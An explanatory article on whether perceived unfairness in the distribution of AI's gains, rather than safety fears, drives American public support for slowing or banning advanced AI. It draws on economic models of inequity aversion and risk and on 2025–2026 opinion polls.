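# Perceived distributional unfairness and public support for restricting advanced AI

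## What counts as unfairness, as safety and as restriction

Perceived distributional unfairness, in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), is the belief that the gains and losses from AI will be distributed in a way that people do not deserve or did not agree to. Researchers study it as a possible source of public support for restriction, meaning any policy that slows, pauses, caps or bans the development of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and their successors). The main rival explanation is safety concern, the worry that AI will cause serious harm, up to human extinction, through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Both worries are common in the United States, where 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for the Associated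 Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a polling center.

That figure does not show people's reasons. In the same survey, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were each something about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize. Many people must have given both answers. It is hard to judge whether a sense of unfairness moves people toward restriction, and how strongly compared with fear for safety, without first separating the different complaints, remedies and kinds of evidence.

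### Four complaints about who gains and who loses

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, worries most about AI taking jobs, including his own. In an interview in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he said he pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. His complaint is about personal job loss.

A retired bookkeeper with no job to lose can still worry that AI will put bookkeepers out of work across the country. Political scientists call worries about the country or workers in general sociotropic. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer find out what each person had been thinking of. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and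 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People weren't assigned to think one way or the other, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, if a pollster doesn't specify whose losses are at stake, respondents are probably answering two different questions.

The complaint about inequality is that the gains will go to the rich. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to run its ordering and dismisses nobody. Profits rise, the shareholders keep the increase, and a cashier's pay stays the same. The cashier has lost nothing in absolute terms but may still object to the split. Americans seem to expect something like this. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a YouGov poll in which they saw low-paid workers as at risk and high earners and technology giants as the likely winners.

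Elite capture is the belief that a small group, such as AI companies and their owners, will take most of the gains or the power that AI brings. It overlaps with inequality where the complaint is about money, but it also includes the distinct complaint that a few companies will have the power to decide for everyone. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, raised this concern about power when she complained to the Associated Press that the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want". In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said that the companies were trying to replace human workers.

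People can fear losing their jobs to AI without thinking it unfair. A trucker may regard losing his job to a machine as bad luck, much as a farmer regards a drought. He perceives distributional unfairness when he thinks that he did not deserve the loss, or that somebody imposed it on him without asking. A survey question about job loss alone does not distinguish these views, so widespread fear of job loss does not show that many people perceive unfairness.

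### What safety concern covers

The main safety concerns are misuse, loss of control and human extinction. Misuse occurs, for example, when a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control means that an AI system does something its makers did not intend and nobody manages to stop it. Extinction, the most extreme concern, received wide attention in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts.

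"Safety" also has a wider meaning. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks, and counts effects on the labor market among the systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. By that classification, a fear of mass unemployment is a safety concern. A comparison between unfairness and safety therefore has to exclude job loss from the safety category, or the two overlap by definition.

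Some survey scales have the same problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured perceived risk with four items: job displacement, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. Someone who fears only job losses and someone who fears only extinction could get the same score. This matters little in a study of whether general attitudes to AI carry over to weapons. But if the score correlated with support for restriction, nobody could tell which worry was responsible.

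Even "human control" is ambiguous, because people who want it may fear that nobody will be able to stop AI, or that executives the public can't vote out will control it. One person can hold several of these worries at once. For example, Theusch, the truck driver, also mentioned the film "Terminator".

### Restriction, regulation and redistribution

Restriction comes in degrees, and people who favor a slowdown may reject a ban. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. General regulation is broader and includes any rules on how companies may build, sell and use AI, such as privacy rules or liability for harm. Many such rules let companies build more capable systems as fast as they like. Redistribution means taxes and transfers that change who ends up with the gains, without restricting development. Compensation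 is closely related and means money, retraining or guarantees for those who lose from AI.

Pollsters often don't distinguish restriction from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. Somebody who wants labels on fake videos can answer "strongly agree" and "too little" without wanting any slowdown. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, which Balara (2025) reported under the headline *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But some of those voters may have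 wanted thorough testing and not necessarily a slower pace.

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic (2026), support varied with the wording. The survey found that 71% wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI. When respondents picked the three measures that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% included putting safety ahead of growth and 27% included slowing AI development for safety. Because respondents could pick only three, some may have left out measures they support, so the 27% does not measure overall support for a slowdown. Still, many respondents who chose putting safety ahead of growth did not choose slowing development.

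Someone angry about inequality has reason to distinguish restriction from redistribution. A technology might add $100 to a town's income, with $90 going to one owner and $10 to everybody else. A $50 tax on the owner, paid out to the others, would leave the owner with $40 and the others with $60. A ban would leave everybody with nothing extra and would not reduce any inequality the town already had. A resident who objects to the split and would like some of the money should prefer the tax. She might support a ban if she expects the owner to block the tax, or if her objection is to the owner's power over the town, which a yearly payment may not reduce. Otherwise, her anger adds to the demand for redistribution but not for restriction.

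### Four meanings of "drives"

The claim that a belief "drives" support for restriction can mean that the belief is widespread, that it ranks first in a list, that people who hold it are more likely to support restriction, or that changing it changes support. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

To find out whether a belief is widespread, a pollster needs a sample that resembles the population. The standard way to get one is a probability panel, which people cannot volunteer to join. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, so that each has a known chance of selection, and then contacts them by mail, email and telephone or in person. For each poll, NORC picks panel members at random and weights their answers to match the population on age, education, past vote and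 other traits. For a poll in July, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports a recruitment rate of about 25% and a completion rate of about 30%, which multiply to an overall response rate of 7.4%. The margin of error of 3.7 percentage points either way covers only chance variation in who is selected, not any differences between people who respond and people who don't that the weights miss.

YouGov, which ran Anthropic's survey, instead fills quotas from an online panel of people who signed up themselves. The huge sample reduced the margin of error to 0.6 points, but it does not correct for any differences between people who join online panels and the rest of the public.

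Even a good sample does not establish why people support a slowdown. If 80% of those who want a slowdown and 80% of those who oppose one fear job losses, that fear cannot explain why the two groups disagree.

Which concern ranks first in a poll depends heavily on which concerns the poll lists. Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, let registered voters choose any of six concerns about AI. Job losses or changes in how people make a living were chosen by 48%, and humans losing control of powerful systems by 46%. The list did not include economic inequality or the power of AI companies.

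A maximum difference test, or MaxDiff, produces a sharper ranking than a rating scale because respondents have to choose and cannot call everything important. They see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling, then repeat this with different sets. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran such a test on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time in 15 rounds, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

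However, the scores only compare the messages with each other, so one would come top even if none of them affected anyone. Ranking first among AI worries also doesn't make a worry salient, meaning important to people compared with other issues. In separate polling in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

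To see whether a belief goes together with support, analysts compare people who hold it with people who do not, usually in a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as age, education and income. Lundgren and Tallberg did this with their question on regulation and found more support among people who saw AI as a high risk. Perceived risk may produce that support, but other explanations fit the result about as well. People who already dislike AI may agree with any complaint about it, or a gloomy view of the future may lead people both to see AI as a high risk and to support regulation. Readers tend to overlook such alternatives. In the experiments reported in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023), people took the phrase "associated with an increased risk of" to mean that one thing causes the other.

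A survey experiment is the most direct way to learn whether changing a belief changes support. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group reads, for example, an article about a few billionaires collecting the profits of AI, the other reads nothing, and both answer the same question about a pause. Because chance alone decided who read the article, researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the article, plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. If 56% of the readers and 50% of the other group support a pause, the effect is 6 percentage points, or six more supporters in every hundred people. The same effect can be reported as a 12% increase over the original 50%, which sounds larger. Statisticians write the average treatment effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a person's answer after reading the article,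 Y(0) is the same person's answer without it, and E is the average over everyone. Nobody can observe both answers from one person, so researchers compare groups.

Asking people directly whether a piece of news changed their minds is a cheap but unreliable way to measure its effect. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people often answer with how much they support a policy rather than how much their support has changed.

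Survey experiments also have weaknesses. The article about billionaires might persuade readers that AI is more powerful, and so more dangerous, than they had thought, and that fear could explain the effect. Or the article might have no effect because everyone, including the comparison group, already knew what it said. Changing a belief may also leave related opinions unchanged. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found in a series of experiments that changing one attitude tended to produce little or no change in related ones, even among people whose opinions fitted together well. They cite a study by Trump and White in which information that changed people's beliefs about the degree of income inequality had little effect on whether they thought the economic system was unfair.

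A conjoint experiment varies the policy instead of the information. People choose repeatedly between two proposals whose features the researchers set at random. In Lundgren and Tallberg's version, one proposal might come from government authorities, apply nationally and aim to protect people from AI harms, while the other came from technology firms, applied internationally and aimed to strengthen innovation. Each of 14,239 respondents made nine such choices. Randomizing the features lets analysts isolate the effect of one by averaging over the others. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines this effect as the average marginal component effect. Respondents chose proposals with a safety aim 12 percentage points more often than proposals with an innovation aim. That average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Where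 the aims differed, the 12-point gap implies that respondents chose the safety proposal about six times in ten.

The random shuffling supports the causal claim that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular. Lundgren and Tallberg also found a stronger preference for safety among respondents who saw AI as risky, but the study did not randomly assign those views, so this correlation doesn't establish that they caused the preference. None of the proposals mentioned a slowdown or a tax.

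## Theory: why an unfair split could make people want to stop a technology

People who dislike how a technology's gains are split may, like the residents of the town, do better to tax the winners than to ban the technology. A theory of how unfairness leads to restriction therefore has to explain why anyone would choose the ban. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations, which differ on whose losses people care about and whether money can make up for them.

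### Losses to oneself and losses to the country

The simplest explanation is that people oppose a technology out of self-interest, because it will make them poorer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. As AI improves, the replaceable workers' wages fall in absolute terms even though the economy grows, so they have a selfish reason to oppose it. But because the economy grows, a tax on the winners could pay the losers enough to leave everybody better off. To hold the after-tax gap between the two groups steady, the government would have to tax a growing share of the winners' wages as AI spreads.

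A selfish worker who expects to receive that money has no reason to want AI stopped. Research on earlier automation fits this. According to the review in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, workers at risk tend to support compensation, but not necessarily social investment such as education, whose benefits come later and are less certain.

Self-interest has a poor record of explaining political opinions, though. Kinder and Kiewiet, in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, found that personal economic grievances hardly influenced how Americans voted in congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. Trade is a closer parallel to AI, because both put some people out of work while the country as a whole may gain. Mansfield and Mutz, in *Support for Free Trade*, found little support for two standard models in which people favor trade if it raises the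 income of workers with their skills or in their industry. Attitudes depended more on how people thought trade affected the American economy as a whole.

Sociotropic concern of this kind could lead people to either support or oppose restricting AI. Someone who expects AI to put millions out of work has a reason to want it slowed, while someone who expects it to make the country richer has a reason to oppose a slowdown, even if their own job is at risk.

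Sociotropic concern is also not the same as altruism, as Kinder and Kiewiet themselves warned in a passage quoted in *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2021). A clerk, for example, may treat national unemployment figures as a forecast of her own job prospects. Kramer went further in *The ecological fallacy revisited*, arguing that all the evidence for sociotropic voting was compatible with self-interest. So if people who worry about "workers in general" are more supportive of slowing AI, they may still be thinking mostly of themselves.

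### Inequity aversion and the ultimatum game

Neither explanation gives people a reason to refuse a technology that makes both them and their country richer. Inequity aversion does. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, defined it as a willingness to give up some material payoff to move toward a more equal outcome. When only two people are involved, their formula for one person's satisfaction, or utility, is

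U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the person's own gain and y is the other person's. The envy weight, α, measures how much the person minds each dollar by which the other is ahead. The guilt weight, β, measures how much the person minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They put no upper limit on α. In a larger group, the person compares with each of the others in turn and averages the results.

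Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept a single cent, and a proposer who knows this should offer no more than that.

Real players behave differently. Fehr and Schmidt collected studies from several countries, covering 875 offers. About 71% of offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. Large stakes did not change the pattern much. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

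In the model, a responder with envy weight α accepts a share only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α) of the total. Somebody with a weight of 0.5 insists on a quarter, and somebody with a weight of 1 insists on a third. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a weight of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4 and insist on 44%. They chose these rough proportions to fit the experimental data. Later experiments found that the model predicts the average behavior of groups better than one person's behavior from one game to the next.

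### A worked example

Suppose AI yields 100 units of income, 90 for an owner and 10 for a worker. If the government stops AI, both get 0. A selfish worker wants AI, because 10 is more than 0. A worker with an envy weight of 0.5 also dislikes the gap of 80 between the two incomes, so her utility is 10 − 0.5 × 80 = −30, and she would rather have no AI.

If the government taxes the owner and pays the worker, each unit transferred adds one to her income and narrows the gap by two, so her utility rises by two. A transfer of 15 raises her utility from −30 to zero. It leaves the owner with 75 and her with 25, the quarter she would insist on in the ultimatum game. If the transfer is any larger, she supports AI. In a population with Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, 70% would reject the original split, and a transfer of slightly more than 15 would cut that to 40%.

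Suppose AI also brings a risk of catastrophe with an expected loss to the worker of 30 units, such as a 3% chance of losing 1,000. The owner faces the same expected loss, so the gap between them does not change. The worker's utility at the original split is now −60, and the transfer she needs to accept AI doubles to 30. With that transfer her income is 40, and subtracting 10 for the remaining gap and 30 for the risk leaves her at zero. If the expected loss is 60, even an equal split gives her only 50 − 60 = −10, and she still wants AI stopped. Some workers would accept the risk for more than half of the income. But once the expected loss exceeds 100, no division of the 100 units would be enough for anyone to accept it.

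Compensation can therefore end opposition that is purely about the split, but not opposition based on a large enough risk. The split also affects how much risk the worker should accept. She should accept an expected loss of up to 50 at an equal split, up to 30 at 60–40, and none at 75–25. At 90–10 she should refuse even perfectly safe AI. Envy makes this effect larger but isn't necessary for it. A selfish worker should accept an expected loss of up to 50 at an equal split and only 10 at 90–10, because she gets less in return for the risk.

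### How much risk growth is worth

Economists have studied the trade-off between income and catastrophe without including envy. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considers how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everybody's consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everybody. Society should continue as long as δ × v is no more than g, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because Jones values a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, then by this rule society should accept an annual risk of 1%, since 6% is less than 10%, but not a risk of 2%, since 12% is more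 than 10%.

As people get richer, v rises and society should eventually stop using AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. With an annual extinction risk of 1%, society should then use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, with a risk aversion of 2 in the standard formula, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people would be 57% richer and the chance of extinction would have been 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar result, in which the tolerable risk of extinction rises with the growth rate but falls almost to zero at a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2.

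Everyone in Jones's model shares equally in the growth, but the same rule can also apply to an unequal split. Someone whose consumption grows by the full 10% a year should accept an annual risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7%, while someone whose consumption grows by only 1% should accept no more than about 0.17%.

However, Jones notes that poor people should accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At a risk aversion of 2, v is only 2.5 for a person living on half the average. If that person gets the full 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 4% a year, well above the average person's 1.7%. If they get only 1% growth, it is 0.4%. Low-paid people could therefore have reason to be the most willing to accept AI's risks or among the most cautious, depending on how much of the growth they expect to get.

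The kind of benefit also affects how much risk people should accept. Jones calculates that people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a one-time extinction risk of 4.9% for fast growth alone, but 29% if AI also halved death rates. In the model, extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. A promise of cures that reach everybody might therefore reduce opposition more than a promise of cash.

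Society could also pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to do so is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight given to future generations. In the worked example, such spending would lower the expected loss from catastrophe, which transfers do not affect.

### Who chose the split, and who can change it later

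Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on who gets what. People may also care about procedural fairness, meaning whether the decision-maker acted in good faith and gave those affected a say. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out to keep the model simple, but they describe an experiment by Blount (1995) that separated the effect of intentions from that of the outcome. Responders in an ultimatum game knew whether a person or a random device had chosen the offer. Some rejected unequal offers even from the random device, so the inequality alone bothered them. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen. Two other studies that Fehr and Schmidt cite found no effect of intentions.

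By analogy, a worker might tolerate a 75–25 split if she thinks market forces produced it, but reject the same split if she thinks AI executives arranged it. Money would then only partly address her objection, and a public vote might do more. Blount's responders had no say in how the offers were made in either condition, so the experiment is better evidence that blame matters than that consent does.

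People also have a practical reason to care who holds power, because promised compensation may never arrive. They may have the same doubt about climate rebates. Suppose the worker in the example sees no risk of catastrophe but only a 50% chance that the government will keep its promise. The promised transfer then has to be 30 instead of 15 to keep her from opposing the technology. If she puts the chance below 37.5%, she opposes it even if the government promises an equal split.

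*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) centers on a similar problem. Earlier economists had argued that groups block a technology when it would reduce their income. Acemoglu and Robinson objected that such groups usually fail, as did the Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines. And a group powerful enough to block a technology could probably tax it instead, which may bring in more money. A powerful group has reason to block a technology if it would lose that power as a result, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate it afterward.

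In their model, a ruler who owns an old business decides whether to keep out a rival with better technology. Blocking pays if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

Here q is the ruler's chance of keeping power after blocking the rival, and s is the chance after letting the rival in. T is the income that comes with power, P the profit of the old business, R the revenue from taxing the new one, and C the cost of blocking. A ruler who is sure to keep power either way (q = s = 1) blocks only if P is greater than R + C. That is never true of a much better technology, because taxing it brings in more than the old business made in profit. If letting the rival in threatens the ruler's hold on power, s is lower and blocking becomes more attractive.

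The evidence is historical. In 1850, Britain had 9,797 km of railway track and Germany had 5,856 km, compared with 1,357 km in the Habsburg empire and 501 km in Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialization threatened landowners' income in all these countries, but that only the Russian and Habsburg elites saw it as a threat to their rule. They call their explanation for this difference speculative, and a comparison of so few countries can't rule out others. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), a later paper, adds that elites are unlikely to block change when political competition is strong, and that threats from abroad may weaken their incentive to block it. Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War. Rivalry with China could weaken support for restricting AI in the same way.

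The theory is about elites and does not transfer easily to ordinary workers. AI companies and their owners have strong reasons to push the technology forward, and workers on their own may be no more powerful than the Luddites were. But workers in a democracy also vote, and they may fear that AI will erode the power they have.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which that fear would be reasonable. In that economy, once AI can do all essential work, labor's share of income falls toward zero and the owners of computers and robots receive nearly all of it. Ownership is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income and more than 0.9 for public stock ownership.

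People whose labor nobody needs cannot threaten to strike, so workers who expect to lose that power have reason to settle how the gains are divided in advance, or to restrict AI while they still can. Growiec and colleagues favor giving everybody a stake in capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes, though they expect owners to have an incentive to evade such taxes and lobby for smaller payments. They assume that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so their proposals would not reassure anyone whose main fear is losing control of AI.

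### From the laboratory to national policy

A responder in the ultimatum game can punish an unfair proposer alone, immediately and with certainty. Nobody can punish an AI company this way, because restricting AI requires collective action, which may take years and may fail.

Laboratory results suggest that the difference matters a great deal. Fehr and Schmidt describe a game in which one proposer faces several responders, and a responder who refuses a bad offer may lose it to another responder. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. They concluded that competition makes fairness irrelevant if none of the competitors can punish the proposer by destroying some of the gains. An employee who refuses to work with AI is in much the same position as these responders, and so is a small country that bans it alone.

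Campaigning for restriction has a related problem, because the campaigner bears the burden but shares the benefit with everybody who wants restriction. In experiments where players could contribute to a common fund, 73% of 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. When players could pay to punish those who contributed little, roughly 80% contributed everything. A political movement can shame people who stay at home but can rarely fine them. The worker in the example would gain 30 units of utility from a ban, but if her effort makes a ban 0.1 percentage points more likely, her expected gain from that effort is only 0.03 units.

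A responder who rejects $10 loses $10, but a survey respondent who says that AI should be stopped gives up nothing immediately. People may therefore support restriction in polls out of a sense of fairness but do little to bring it about, or change their minds when they learn what they would lose.

It is also unclear whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study in which workers at nonunion firms compared themselves only with their own firm and their colleagues there. Suppose that AI gives 99 workers 10 units each and gives one owner 90 units for every worker, or 8,910 in all. A worker with an envy weight of 0.5 who compares herself with everybody has a utility of about −35 and opposes AI. If she compares herself only with the other workers, who gain as much as she does, her utility is 10 and she supports AI. Even if she compares herself with the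 owner, she may not resent the gap if she thinks it is fair, and some experiments suggest that people do not see automation as especially unfair.

### What each explanation predicts

Surveys and experiments can help distinguish these explanations, because each implies something different about who would support restriction and what would change their minds.

| Reason for wanting restriction | Who should support it most | What should reduce support |
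|---|---|---|
| Personal loss | People whose own jobs AI threatens | A guaranteed job or income for them personally |
| Loss to the country | People who expect AI to harm the national economy or workers in general, whatever their own job | Good news about national employment |
| Unequal split | People who believe that owners will take most of the gains, even if everybody gains something | Redistribution |
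| Unfair procedure | People who think companies imposed AI on them | A public say in the decision, even if the split stays the same |
| Loss of power | People who doubt that they could enforce promises later | Compensation that is hard to take back, such as shares handed out in advance |
| Danger | People who expect a catastrophe | Evidence that the risk is lower; money should do little if the risk is large |

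Many people probably have more than one of these reasons, so a single question about compensation will not separate the reasons. A better test would vary danger and compensation independently. In the worked example, a transfer of 20 is enough to win the worker's support if AI is safe, but not if the expected loss from catastrophe is 30. Compensation should therefore have less effect on respondents who read that AI is very dangerous. If it reduces their support for restriction as much as it does other respondents', danger is probably not their main reason for wanting AI stopped.

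## Opinion polls: what people fear and what they want done

American polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that the public is worried about AI, but the top worry depends on how pollsters ask.

### Job loss tops many lists of fears

For Anthropic's survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents selected the harms that personally concerned them from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss was the most common fear overall (64%), in every state, and in both parties (67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans). The next most common were people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Crime, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue".

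Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whether their concern was mild or severe, so the 64% measures how widespread the fear is but not how strong it is.

It also mixes fear for oneself with fear for others. Polls that separate the two get higher numbers for the country than for the household. In June 2026, 71% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May, 65% said AI would decrease the number of jobs available in the country. By comparison, about half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their own household out of work, according to a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Lange and Rozen's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In a YouGov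 poll for The Economist in May, 51% were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on.

Some of the people who expect job losses must therefore expect them to affect others and not themselves. A few of these people are presumably retired.

Some polls find more concern about other harms than about job loss. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various aspects of life, and 63% said it hurts privacy while 56% said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. Two of the options in that poll were about electricity, so respondents had two chances to choose that topic.

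Job loss and human control rank equally when people are asked what the government should do. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, about eight in ten rated each as extremely or very important. Only about half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which of the top two they would give up if they had to choose.

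### How many people fear extinction?

Three polls within five months of each other give very different impressions of how many Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, conducted with The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument, conducted between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said extinction because of AI was likely.

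These answers are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned about it and still correctly say that it is unlikely. In the worked example of the AI owner and the worker, a 3% chance of a large enough loss doubled the compensation the worker required. Asking whether extinction is likely therefore misses many people who have a safety reason to want restriction. Questions about concern overcount them, because respondents can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction when a pollster raises it.

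Human misuse of AI seems to worry people more than rogue machines do. In a Quinnipiac University poll where people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of the risks on ABC's list, AI hacking secure computer systems had the highest share of people seeing a high risk (73%), and that is also something a criminal might do.

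### Inequality and company power rarely get their own question

Most of these polls have an item about jobs and at least one about safety, but far fewer have separate items about inequality or elite capture. The table shows the results for each complaint in four polls with quite different questions.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Job loss | Safety | Inequality or elite capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
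| Anthropic, Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Whether each harm worries them | 64% | 52% at most | Not reported |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Whether AI companies are trying to bring it about | 78% (replacing workers) | Not asked | 78% (more power for themselves) |
| Labow (AP-NORC), Sept. 2026 | Whether it should be a government priority | About 80% (protecting workers) | About 80% (human control) | Not reported |
| ABC News, Oct. 2026 | Whether the risk is high | 65% | 73% (hacking), 33% (extinction) | 54% (inequality) |

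ABC's poll is the most useful of the four because it measured concern about inequality and job loss in the same format. Fewer people saw a high risk of growing inequality than of job loss, and views on inequality divided much more by party. 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of growing inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans, while majorities of both parties saw a high risk of job loss. A campaign for restriction that wants Republican support should probably talk about jobs rather than inequality, though a poll of beliefs cannot show which message would persuade people.

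Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of inequality, which suggests that the concern is not limited to people who expect to lose out.

YouGov's poll for The Economist asked how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of those polled, 64% thought this slightly or very unlikely, 28% somewhat likely and 8% very likely. An answer of "unlikely" doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects an unfair outcome. They might expect the gains to reach nine people in ten rather than everyone, or they might expect no gains at all.

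Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This figure does not measure how people expect the gains to be divided within the United States.

The best evidence on elite capture is the CBS question, which asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four aims. Power and replacing workers tied for the most yes answers, but 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier. Many respondents evidently believe that AI companies are both grasping and useful. The question was about motives, and people may doubt that the companies will achieve their aims.

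Questions about trust measure something close to the same complaint. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may distrust the companies because they think them greedy, but also because they think them careless, which is a safety concern.

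Trust in the government is not much higher. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of respondents trusted it, and in May CBS News found that 67% of Americans expected that government policy would not ensure AI is used appropriately. By the argument about broken promises, people who doubt the government have reason to doubt that it will pay compensation, and so to prefer restriction, but they have just as much reason to doubt that it would enforce a restriction.

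### What people want done

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 59% in a Fox News poll in January 2026, 71% in the Economist's poll in May, and 64% in AP-NORC's poll in September. Only 2% in the May poll and 8% in the September poll said AI was moving too slowly.

People who say AI is moving too fast might still not want the government to do anything about it. People can also worry about AI without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that she worried AI would be overused and make people lazy, but that the speed didn't really bother her.

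When polls offer a choice of policies, more people choose to slow AI development than to stop it. A Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News got a similar result in September and also found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

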